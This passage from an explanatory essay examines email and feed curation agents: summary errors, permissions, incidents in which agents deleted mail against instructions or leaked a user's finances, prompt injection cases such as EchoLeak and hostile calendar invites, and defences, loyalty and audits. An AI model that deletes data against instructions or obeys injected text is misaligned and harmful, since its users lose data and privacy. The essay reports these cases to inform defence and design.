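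Apple first replied that the AI summaries were optional and improving. The BBC answered that they "do not reflect the original BBC content" and were sometimes entirely wrong, as heise online's *Confusing AI summaries* reported. Apple then suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps, according to Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story*. Silicon Republic reported that Apple planned to bring them back in italics, with a warning of possible errors and a way to turn them off for each app from the lock screen.

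Those changes show readers that software wrote the summary, which at least protects the BBC's name. They don't help anyone find the mistakes, because correct and false summaries carry the same italics and warning. Willison concluded that nobody should publish such summaries without human review. A newspaper could follow that advice, but Marta's mail is private, so nobody else can review a summary of it before she sees it.

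The BBC case came to light because thousands of people received the same headline and the BBC could compare the alert with its own story. An error in a summary of one person's email is less likely to be noticed because only that person sees it. There is more evidence about errors in news. A study of AI assistants that the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025 found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers to questions about the news, and major inaccuracies in 20%. Condensing one email is easier than answering a question from many sources, and the models have since improved, so these figures are not a reliable estimate of how often email summaries are wrong.

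Summaries are becoming the normal way to start reading a long email conversation. On 10 November 2026, Google (2026) began extending Gmail's summaries to all adult users with work or school accounts, switched on by default. According to Google's help page, AI Inbox also presents tasks and topics as summaries, each with a link to the email or other source behind it. A link helps only if the user has a reason to follow it, which an agent could provide by copying the most important details, such as dates, amounts, refusals and conditions, word for word from the email. Marta would then see the supplier's own words, "unless customs holds it".

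## What the agent may do, and who can give it orders

A wrong summary leaves the original email in place. When an agent can also archive messages, delete them and reply to them, its mistakes change Marta's mailbox or reach other people, so she has to decide what it may do without her. The permissions below are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Permission | Example | What it takes to undo a mistake |
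|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Propose archiving an old supplier's newsletter | Nothing, because nothing has happened yet |
| Label | Mark an email "can wait" | Change the label |
| Archive | Move an email out of the inbox | Move it back, if she knows to look for it |
| Unsubscribe or decline | Leave a mailing list, or turn down a briefing | Sign up again, or explain herself to an organiser who has seen the refusal |
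| Delete | Put an email in the bin | Restore it before the mail service empties the bin, often after 30 days |
| Reply | Tell a supplier that Friday is fine | Write again and hope the supplier hasn't acted on the first answer |

Deleting an email affects only Marta's copy, but unsubscribing notifies the sender, and a spammer may take that as proof that somebody reads the address. Marta can also attach conditions to the agent's permissions. For example, she might let it delete delivery notifications only after a month, or accept meetings only with her own team.

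### Why reversibility matters most

The number of steps an agent automates is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. Suppose one agent labels 1,000 emails and gets 30 wrong. If Marta corrects each in ten seconds, she loses five minutes. If another agent sends a single reply accepting a price she meant to negotiate, the hospital may have to honour that price.

The expected loss from an action depends on four things:

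expected loss = e × [d × r + (1 − d) × h]

Here e is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the chance that the user notices in time, r is the loss from repairing the mistake, and h is the harm if she doesn't notice. Suppose the agent is wrong about 3% of the emails it archives, Marta notices half of these mistakes in time, a repair counts as a loss of 1, and an unnoticed mistake counts as a loss of 20. The expected loss is 0.03 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 20), or about 0.3 per archived email. Now suppose only 1% of its replies are wrong and Marta again notices half the mistakes, but a repair counts as 50 and an unnoticed mistake as 200. The expected loss is 0.01 × (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 200), or 1.25 per reply, which is about four times the loss per archived email even though replies are wrong a third as often.

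Undoing an action doesn't always undo its consequences. If the agent archives a shortage notice on Monday and Marta doesn't find it until Thursday, the email is intact, but the wholesaler may have already sold the stock.

### Approvals, undo periods and logs

Approval requests let the user stop a mistake before it happens, but they take the user's attention. If the agent asks Marta about 40 actions a day and she spends ten seconds on each, she loses nearly seven minutes a day. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, she will see one about every 25 days, after approving roughly a thousand harmless ones. By then she may have stopped reading them. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guide to designing safer agents, acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly. Marta's agent should therefore ask only about actions that are hard to undo.

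An undo period lets the agent act but delays the effect. Gmail can hold a sent message for up to 30 seconds, and an agent could hold a routine reply for an hour and list it as pending. The user can ignore the list when the replies are fine, but the delay protects her from a bad reply only if she checks the list before that reply is sent. The delay also makes urgent replies late.

A log lets the user trace a mistake and reverse others like it, though it doesn't prevent any by itself. It is also another record of her private affairs that somebody could steal. The software that carries out the actions should write the log, because a language model's own account of its work can be wrong, as the agent's labels were in the inbox that Lucca studied.

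### An instruction that disappeared

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had deleted email from her main inbox against her instructions. According to TechBriefly (2026), she had told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

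Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly reported more than 200 deleted emails, and OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reported "hundreds". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete" them. All three are based on Yue's report, so the two that agree don't independently confirm each other.

Yue blamed context compaction, which is a plausible cause, though the diagnosis is her own. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, the agent software replaces earlier text with a shorter version, and Yue's instruction disappeared in the process. This would explain why the agent had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox, if that inbox was small enough not to fill the window. Another user suspected that other instructions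 had told the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

Her safeguard was an instruction that the agent had to remember. Setting the mail account to let the agent read emails but not delete them would have kept them safe even if the agent forgot every instruction.

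The case also shows that a stop button is a weak safeguard. In September a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, according to ClawBeat's *'I broke something'* (2026), which summarised a TechRadar report. At that speed, a user who took ten seconds to react would lose about 4,800 files.

An agent with read-only access can still leak private information. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) describes an agent that Shane Mac, the head of a software company, set up to report each month on his personal bank accounts. The agent could only read the accounts, and Mac told it to report to a private group chat called "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, it posted his balance, savings and largest expenses in his company's "Exec-team" channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Mac had connected Slack to a different agent, but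 all his agents shared the same connections. Each permission looked reasonable by itself, but the combination allowed the leak. Mac responded by disconnecting everything.

### Dots and Muse

General agents with such connections are now ordinary consumer products. OpenAI's Dots are assistants in ChatGPT that keep working between conversations. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened them to subscribers on ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month. Before that, personal accounts needed a plan starting at $100, except for some Plus subscribers in a November test (Keverenge 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). OpenAI says in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that a dot can watch for a rise in an internet bill, or spot a clash in a volunteer rota and help rearrange the shifts.

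Users can write "Custom Rules" for what a dot may do on its own, and a separate check takes place before it acts, as described in OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Dots can also log in to websites with saved passwords once the user approves. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the browser's cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). If Marta approves a login so her dot can look up one delivery date, the dot stays signed in to the supplier's ordering site after it finds the date.

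Meta launched Muse, its personal agent, in the United States on 8 September 2026. By late October more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), though they may not all have connected their email. Meta (2026) said at the launch that users choose whether Muse may only read their email or also send it. Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something, and keeps a record of what it has done and plans to do.

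A separate program called Sentinel sits between Muse and the internet. Muse proposes an action, and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Sheasha writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026) that Meta assumed the agent might be under attack, so it gave Muse no way to override Sentinel. This addresses Yue's problem better than a more strongly worded instruction would, because the check doesn't depend on what the agent remembers.

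The protective layers can also have faults. Later in September, Reuters relayed a report that an outside researcher had found a flaw that could have let an attacker reach a user's dedicated virtual machine, where Muse keeps that user's data. Meta responded in part by adding a clearer safety warning, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026).

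Neither product is mainly a curation agent, but either becomes one if Marta connects her mail and tells it to filter out supplier newsletters. It may have far more powers than that job needs.

### When a stranger's text becomes an order

No attacker was involved in Yue's and Mac's cases, but attackers can exploit an agent through prompt injection, in which the agent takes a stranger's text as an instruction. OpenAI gives the hypothetical example of an email that tricks an agent into forwarding the user's tax documents to the attacker.

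An ordinary mail program keeps commands separate from content, so it can display the words "delete everything" without deleting anything. A language model receives Marta's rules and the stranger's email as the same kind of text. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". Training makes the model more likely to obey Marta than the stranger, but does not guarantee that it will.

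A curation agent is exposed to manipulation because its job is to read what strangers send. Anyone who knows Marta's address can send text to her agent, and anyone whose post might interest her can reach it through her feed. An older spam filter also reads strangers' mail, but it only produces a score, so a sender can cause a wrong score but can't make the filter forward her files.

The agent also can't protect itself by ignoring every request from outsiders. When a supplier writes "Please confirm the order by Friday," Marta needs to know about it. The agent should treat the request as information about what the supplier wants, and let Marta decide whether it becomes a task, case by case or through a rule she has already set.

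That rule is harder to apply when other people may properly give the agent some instructions. According to Keverenge, Dots will soon have their own email addresses, so users can copy them into a conversation. Copying an agent in should not give everyone in the conversation full authority over it. If Marta copies her Dot into an exchange with a supplier to arrange a delivery, the supplier may reasonably ask it for a free hour on Tuesday. If the supplier asks whom she is meeting on Monday, the Dot should refuse, because she only gave it authority to find a time.

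### Three things an attack needs

According to Meta's guide, the most serious harm is possible only when an agent reads text from people the user has no reason to trust, has access to private data or sensitive systems, and can change something or communicate with the outside. Meta says an agent should meet no more than two of these three conditions in one session. If it needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should supervise it. Meta credits Simon Willison's similar idea of a "lethal trifecta" as one inspiration for the rule.

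The guide's example is a spam email with instructions for a mail assistant to send the contents of the inbox to the attacker. Removing any one ingredient stops the attack.

| What Marta removes | How | What a hostile message can still do | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | The agent reads only email from people she has approved | Little, unless somebody takes over an approved account | Sorting of mail from new senders |
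| Private data | The agent reads public posts and has no access to her mail or files | Distort her feed, or misuse whatever the agent can do in public | Help with her inbox |
| Acting and sending | The agent sorts and summarises, and she approves anything that leaves | Push itself up the list, or corrupt a summary | Automatic replies |

The first option seriously limits triage. An agent restricted to known senders would have left more than a third of the email in Lucca's sample unsorted. For Marta, the unsorted email could include the first notice from a new wholesaler. The second option suits a feed agent, but a detailed profile of her wishes is itself private data.

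The third usually suits an inbox best, because Marta keeps most of the benefit of sorting and can write her own replies. A false summary can still mislead her, and according to the guide, its rule doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's answers. The designer also has to find every way information can leave the agent, including ones that don't look like sending.

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, could email the user's own inbox without approval. Willison (2026) described a finding that opening such a message could leak data to an outsider, even though it went only to the user, because of how the mail program displayed it. The leaked data could include links that gave access to the user's stored files.

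The rule also doesn't cover ordinary mistakes. Mac's agent had access to private data and could post, and it embarrassed him without any hostile text prompting it.

### Demonstrations on mail and calendars

The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Labs disclosed in June 2025. Copilot answers questions by drawing on a user's work documents and messages. In *The Prompt Injection Problem*, manveerc writes that a single hostile email could expose emails, OneDrive files and Teams chats without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

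Two months later, *Invitation Is All You Need*, a study of Google's Gemini assistant by Nassi, Cohen and Yair, showed that text in a calendar invitation could lead Gemini to delete appointments, expose emails or operate devices in the user's home. Google, which the researchers had warned in advance, added software to detect hostile text, stricter handling of links and more requests for confirmation. These repairs evidently didn't fix the whole problem, because in January 2026 the security firm Miggo described another way an invitation could expose the details of private meetings. Google blocked that too.

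A hostile web page can be as dangerous as a hostile email if the agent has access to the user's mail. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes tests of Perplexity's browser in which web pages caused the assistant to collect the contents of a Gmail account and send them to an attacker. Perplexity fixed the flaws before launch. A curation agent that opens links to summarise them faces the same risk.

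In December 2025 The Decoder reported that OpenAI had used an automated attacker to test the agent in its browser, ChatGPT Atlas. The attacker planted an email that made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it.

These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but not how common they are. Sublime Security, which sells email protection, reports that the prompt injections it usually sees are more modest attempts to get an AI security filter to treat a message as harmless. The company has a commercial interest in describing threats, though here it is playing down the most dramatic one.

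### Defences and their limits

One defence is to separate reading from acting. Marta's agent could use one model to read each email and let it return only a date and a label from a fixed list. A second program would act on these without seeing the email. A hostile sender could then get an email mislabelled but couldn't order a deletion.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested a more flexible version called CaMeL. It turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any untrusted text, then tracks where each piece of data may go. In a standard set of tests, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, while an unprotected agent completed 84%. The method works best when the user can state the task in advance. If Marta asks an agent to do whatever her emails require, the plan has to come from the emails, so it is no longer separate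 from untrusted text.

Restricting permissions is simpler. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes a connector between AI assistants and a mail account. Its developer left out some tools instead of guarding them, and made the connector refuse certain recipients depending on where the assistant had seen the address. Refusing recipients could block mail to an address that a stranger had slipped into a message, but it is less useful when the attacker is the sender, because a normal reply already goes to that person.

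*OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a broader restriction, a Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT meant to curb data theft through prompt injection. Users can also restrict an agent by how they word a request. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, OpenAI warns against instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" because they make it easier for hidden text to steer the agent. Marta would do better to ask for a list of supplier emails that mention a date.

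Confirmation catches an attack only if the user can see what is wrong. A prompt that reads "Send reply?" gives Marta very little to check. A useful request would show the recipient, the full text, any attachments and the email that prompted it. Even then, she may not realise that a hostile message shaped the draft, and approval fatigue makes her more likely to miss it.

Developers also train models to resist injection. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on about 0.05% of attacks delivered directly in chat, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The model failed more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content, which is how they would reach a curation agent. Even at the 0.05% rate, someone who sent one malicious message to each of a million agents would succeed about 500 times. A less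 skilled attacker might succeed less often than OpenAI's automated one, but could keep trying.

Low failure rates also depend on who is attacking. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original tests had found almost no successful attacks. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the manipulation of people, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands will miss some of them. OpenAI says prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

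Combining defences helps most when they fail for different reasons. If a model obeys one hostile email in 2,000 and a permission check blocks nine in ten of the resulting actions, one email in 20,000 succeeds, provided the two failures are unrelated. A second language model that reads the same email may make the same mistake, whereas a mail account that doesn't permit sending will block any attempt to send, however persuasive the email is.

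Sheasha describes both kinds of protection in Muse and expects mistakes to continue. Meta offers up to $130,000 to anyone who reports a successful prompt injection affecting one user.

### Writing to please the filter

Senders can influence an agent without giving it orders. Marketers have long written web pages to rank well in search engines, and they have the same reason to write emails that a filter will mark as important.

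Some writing aimed at the filter helps the reader. If a wholesaler learns that agents look for product names and dates, it may move "amoxicillin, last orders Friday" from the fourth paragraph to the subject line, which helps Marta even when she reads the email herself. A shop that calls an ordinary sale a "final deadline" is also writing for the filter, but it misdescribes its message. If the shop hides a line telling the agent to mark the email as urgent, that is prompt injection, because the line tries to direct the agent, whereas even a false deadline only describes the message.

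Exaggeration harms each user less than inbox theft does, but far more senders have a reason to try it. Marta's filter shows her about 17 emails a day, 11 of them unimportant. If senders learned how the filter works and tripled the number of unimportant emails that get through, she would have about 40 to read. She could make the filter stricter, but it would hide more emails she needs.

A better response is to rely on evidence that senders can't write themselves, such as how often Marta has answered them and whether she found their last "deadline" worth knowing about. The agent could stop trusting a shop's claims of urgency after three false ones. This puts new senders at a disadvantage, including a wholesaler with a genuine shortage to report, so the agent should still show Marta a few of their messages.

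## Whose interests the agent serves

A shop that wants Marta's attention has to write an email that gets past her filter, but the company that makes the filter can change what it lets through. If the company earns a commission from one wholesaler, it could put that wholesaler's notices first and a rival's lower down, and Marta would see nothing wrong on her screen.

An agent is loyal if it selects what the user would want if she could see everything it left out. This tests the agent's general standard, so occasional random misses don't make it disloyal, but misses that consistently favour somebody else do.

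An agent can be accurate and still put its maker's interests ahead of its user's. Suppose eight wholesalers report shortages in one week, and Marta's digest includes only the notices from the five that pay the agent's maker. Every sentence in the digest may be true, but she would object if she saw the other three notices.

Loyalty also differs from obedience. When Marta asks her agent to filter out party politics, a loyal agent may warn her that the rule could also hide news she needs. If she keeps the rule, the agent should follow it. An obedient agent can still be disloyal, because instructions leave gaps. Marta asked for shortage notices but didn't say whose should come first, so an agent could follow her instructions and still order the notices to serve someone else's interests.

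Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as the difference that a commercial intervention makes to the probability of an outcome. For a notice in Marta's inbox, that would be:

influence = P(shown, with the intervention) − P(shown, without it)

If the chance that a rival wholesaler's notice reaches her falls from 90% to 70% after the commission deal, the influence is −20 percentage points, and she misses two more notices in every ten on average. The formula doesn't measure whether the agent served her interests before the deal. A model that already rated small wholesalers as less trustworthy could hide their notices without any commercial influence.

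### Advertising in assistants

Qiu and Mei reviewed what the main companies had published about advertising and shopping in their assistants as of May 2026.

| Assistant | Published position in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads below answers on the Free and Go plans |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below answers, chosen using the whole conversation, with a line explaining the connection |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and, in some markets, inside the AI summary of search results |
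| Meta AI | Help with shopping, but no disclosed paid placement in chats; conversations may affect ads on Meta's other services |
| Perplexity | Product listings and purchases, but advertisers can't pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | No ads, and no influence from advertisers on answers |

OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT in January, two days after Google insisted it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI began testing the ads in the United States in February, and by August they had reached Britain, Brazil, Japan and several other countries. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that ads don't influence answers and that advertisers can't see people's chats. The company matches ads to the current topic, past chats and earlier reactions to ads, but keeps them away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

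The systems have since become more elaborate. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that works out what a user wants over several turns of a conversation and runs auctions for the ad space. In October OpenAI was also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT processes a prompt (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*). Google may be changing course too. A Google DeepMind job listing points to ads in Gemini based on users' conversations (Dosi, 5 December 2026, *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*).

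A labelled ad below a digest doesn't make the agent disloyal to Marta, because she can see the ad and ignore it. The danger is that a company could sell places in the digest itself. A label could then show her which notice somebody paid for, but not which notice it displaced. OpenAI's promise about answers would rule out such sales if it covers digests, though Marta couldn't tell from reading her digests whether the company was keeping it.

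Subscriptions pay for some mail-sorting agents, such as OpenAI's Dots and, for personal accounts, Gmail's AI Inbox. OpenAI said in February that its Plus plan, the cheapest that includes Dots, would have no ads. But a subscription doesn't remove a company's other interests. Google and Meta, which makes Muse, sell both subscriptions and ads. Some feeds, like the Bluesky feed that runs on a gaming PC, cost so little to run that one person can support them.

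### Other reasons to favour somebody else

A provider may favour its own services even when no advertiser pays it to. *Google Is Hiring To Generate AI Content For Discover* (Southern, 2026) reports that in October Google was hiring teams to generate AI content for Discover, its personalised feed, and to recommend that content to users. The job listings show that Google would both produce some of the content and choose what to recommend, but they don't show that it will rank its own material above other publishers' articles.

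Commissions create a similar conflict. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) cites Daydream, an AI shopping service that takes a 20% commission on the sales it generates. If a partner's shoes cost $100 and equally good ones from another shop cost $80, the service earns $20 by recommending the partner's pair and nothing by recommending the cheaper one.

A provider that sells subscriptions has a reason to seem indispensable. On a day with nothing important, a loyal agent should tell Marta so in one line. An agent designed to keep her subscribed might pad the digest to make her feel she is getting her money's worth. It might also give low priority to an email announcing a rise in its own price, or make it hard for her to move her instructions to a competitor. These examples are hypothetical, but TikTok's limit on how far its screen-time tools could reduce usage shows that such incentives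 can shape a product.

Governments can also pressure a provider, as Bluesky's compulsory labels in five countries show. If a government ordered Marta's provider to hide posts about a strike by health workers, the provider might have no lawful way to refuse. If the law allowed it, a loyal agent would at least tell her that it had withheld something.

Publishers have a claim as well, since many depend on income from ads that an agent's summary leaves out. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) considers two remedies: sharing ad revenue with the companies that run the agents, or requiring agents to show a publisher's ads in return for access to its articles. Revenue sharing would give those companies a new reason to prefer some publishers over others. Compulsory ads would be less of a threat to the agent's loyalty to its user if the agent labelled them and kept them out of its ranking.

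### Preferences nobody intended

A model can also favour some sources because of what it learned in training. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on choosing news stories, research papers and sellers. The task is close to a curation agent's, except that the models weren't choosing for a particular user.

In the controlled tests, the team gave a model two items with the same meaning but different source names. A model that judged only the content would choose each source about half the time, but several models had strong preferences, which often depended sensibly on the subject. The models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, but only 19% when it was computer vision. Other preferences made less sense. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated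 Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its X handle.

The team then tested the models on real articles about 3,855 news events. For each event, a model chose between three articles, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names without changing the articles, the choices shifted noticeably, and right-leaning articles did well under left-leaning or centrist names. So the models were responding largely to the name. Telling the models not to favour any source did little, and sometimes strengthened the preference.

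More specific instructions worked better. When the models chose between Amazon sellers, telling GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price raised how often it chose the cheapest seller from 48.4% to 70%, and telling it to prioritise speed raised how often it chose the fastest from 53.9% to 69.3%. Even without instructions, the models gave more weight to price and ratings than Amazon's algorithm for choosing a default seller, which heavily favours products that Amazon sells or ships. An outside agent may therefore serve a shopper better than the platform does, even if the agent has biases of its own.

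For Marta, the main risk is that a model favors large, familiar companies and ranks a small wholesaler's notice too low. Instructing the model to "rank notices by medicine and date, whoever sent them" might help her, but "don't be biased" probably won't. Her agent could also hide the senders' names from the model while it ranks, then put them back, but the model would lose a useful clue about which notices are reliable.

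Khan and colleagues tested mostly small models that newer ones have since overtaken. Newer models may still have the problem, because the larger models in the study tended to have stronger preferences.

*A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) also tested selection, but of ads rather than news. The researchers changed only the retailer's name in 2,000 pairs of searches and ads, and a model estimated how likely each ad was to be relevant. The average estimate ranged from 55.8% to 60.7% across six substituted names. That gap wouldn't matter for a clearly relevant ad, but it could decide which of two close candidates appeared.

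Other studies tested how models answer questions. They are weaker evidence about curation, because citing sources for an answer is a different task from choosing among articles that have already arrived. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) found that ChatGPT and Claude cited mostly left-leaning outlets when they checked claims, while the pattern was less clear for Gemini.

In an earlier experiment, most of 23 models recommended a more expensive sponsored flight when their instructions nudged them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reproduced the effect and found that a short request from the user, about thirty tokens (words or parts of words), removed it in all twelve models tested. Harmful sponsored products remained a problem. The request suits a shopper who knows she is choosing a flight, but Marta can't ask for a comparison with an email she doesn't know exists.

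### A legal duty to put the user first

Some legal scholars want to treat AI agents or their developers as fiduciaries, people whom the law requires to put somebody else's interests before their own. For curation agents, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The user gives the provider wide discretion over what she sees.
2. She can't easily check how the provider uses it.
3. The law already imposes a duty of loyalty on people in similar positions, such as lawyers and trustees.
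4. So the law should impose one on the provider of a curation agent.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) traces the duty of loyalty to the common law, which requires human agents to act loyally in everything connected with their role. According to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), no such duty currently covers conversational AI. If one did, a provider would have to disclose a conflict of interest, eliminate it, or refuse the task.

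*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) places the duty on the developer, which makes sense because software can't pay damages. Developers could still charge for their products, but couldn't design them to increase engagement, retention or revenue at the user's expense. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) says a company could breach its duty of loyalty by giving an agent secret instructions that conflict with the user's. Under such a duty, Marta's provider could charge her a fee, but couldn't secretly tell the agent to favour one wholesaler.

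The comparison with lawyers and trustees is the weakest step in the argument. A spam filter also has discretion that users can't easily check, and few people would call its maker a fiduciary. The comparison is more convincing for an agent that knows Marta's private wishes, reads all her mail and comes with a promise to act for her. A provider could try to avoid the duty by describing its agent as just a tool in the terms of service, so a law would have to base the duty on what the product does and how the company advertises it.

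People also disagree about what is in a user's interest. Tomas wants angry posts about his football club, and a provider might cite its duty as a reason to soften them. *AI Agents and the Law* treats a similar case, in which a developer's own idea of harmlessness overrides the user's wishes, as a possible breach of loyalty. The duty is easier to apply if it mainly forbids conflicts of interest. A court doesn't need to decide what is good for Tomas to rule that a provider shouldn't take money from a club owner to hide the posts from him.

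Providers also have obligations to people other than their users. Marta's agent shouldn't copy her sister's private photos to a server just because that would improve its ranking. The law limits what a lawyer may do for a client, and *AI Agents and the Law* accepts a similar limit for AI agents. But a limit that covers only illegal acts doesn't settle other questions, such as what an agent owes to publishers whose articles it summarises.

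The most practical objection to a duty of loyalty is that breaches are hard to detect. If Marta never sees a rival wholesaler's notice, she won't know to complain. Even if she finds it later, the provider can call the omission an ordinary mistake, and one missing email isn't enough to prove otherwise. The duty would therefore achieve little unless the law also required records that could reveal a pattern of such omissions.

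### How to find what is missing

*Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* (Lazar, 2024) points out that filtering also determines what a person won't see. Marta might notice a false sentence in a summary because it is on her screen, but if the agent filters out a notice, it looks to her as if nobody sent one.

A log of hidden items lets a user review what the agent kept from her. For email, she can check that the log is complete, because her mail account has its own record of what arrived. If 120 emails came in and the agent showed her 17, the log should list the other 103. A feed has no such total, since the agent could have drawn on millions of posts. The log for a feed should at least list the posts the agent fetched and rejected, along with the sources it searched.

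Few people will read 103 entries a day, so the agent could show Marta a random sample. If a share s of the hidden emails should have reached her, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one of them is:

chance = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If she checks five hidden emails a day for 30 days, at thirty seconds each, she will spend two and a half minutes a day and have a sample of 150. If 1% of the hidden emails were wrongly hidden, she has about a 78% chance of finding at least one. With the filter described earlier, which hides about 0.3 important emails a day, the chance falls to about 35% because mistakes are rarer. Software that the provider can't influence should draw the sample, because a disloyal provider could leave out the emails it wrongly hid.

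Marta could also give the same mail and instructions to a second agent from another company and look at the items on which the two disagree. However, Khan and colleagues found that models with strong preferences tended to prefer the same sources, so the two agents might agree and still both rank the same small wholesaler too low. A simple rule that lists every email from her approved wholesalers would be a more independent check, and it would not give another company access to her inbox.

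### An audit with 1,120 accounts

None of these checks shows how an agent treats people in general, but an outside auditor can find out by creating many test accounts and comparing what they receive. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, did this on X with 1,120 accounts from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the American presidential election.

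The team wrote 14 personas, each with an age, gender, home, education and political outlook drawn from population data, and gave each persona 80 accounts. GPT-4o controlled the accounts, reading each post and deciding whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts never posted. Each was scheduled to browse eight times a day, split evenly between X's algorithmic "For You" feed and the "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order.

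Comparing the two feeds provided a baseline. Lazar notes that without one, it is unclear what it means for an algorithm to amplify a post. The table shows each kind of post's share of the feed and how much more or less common it was in "For You" than in "Following".

| Kind of post | Share of "Following" | Share of "For You" | Change, all accounts | Change, left-leaning accounts | Change, right-leaning accounts |
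|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |

Chance could explain the overall decrease in left-leaning posts and the small changes of −1.4% and −4.0%, but not the rise in right-leaning posts. That rise was about the same for both groups, so it doesn't look like an attempt to show people posts they agree with. An average would also have hidden that the increase in toxic posts fell on left-leaning accounts.

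The audit shows what X's feed did, but not why. "For You" also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking. All the accounts were new, the election made the period unusual, and X has since changed its ranking. GPT-4o's choices may also have influenced what the accounts saw.

The team's other comparison is a better model for auditing a curation agent. Within each persona, 20 accounts kept the original profile, and three other groups of 20 each changed only the age, gender or location that X could see or infer. All 80 accounts followed the same prompt, so a consistent difference between the groups would come from X's response to the profile. On average the changes had little effect. But 26 of 252 comparisons were statistically significant, about twice as many as chance would produce, and the direction of the effects varied between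 personas. The team treats this part as exploratory.

An auditor could test Marta's agent in the same way, by setting up inboxes with identical instructions and sending them pairs of shortage notices that differ only in whether the wholesaler pays the provider. Suppose the agent hides 5% of notices from paying wholesalers and 8% from the others. If Marta received 50 of each in a year, she would miss two or three from paying wholesalers and four from the others, a difference that looks like chance. Across 1,000 test inboxes with ten pairs each, the agent would hide about 500 notices from paying wholesalers and 800 from the others.

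A gap that large would show that the agent treats the two groups differently, though the model's bias toward familiar names could be the cause. If the provider cooperated, the auditor could check by repeating the test with invented wholesalers and giving half of them a commission deal. Without its cooperation, the auditor has to keep the accounts from looking like tests, because a provider that could recognise the test inboxes could make the agent serve the user's interests in those and leave it unchanged in everyone else's. Morosini and colleagues matched each account's internet address to its supposed home and added human-like pauses. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes similar precautions.

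## How filters change beliefs and public debate

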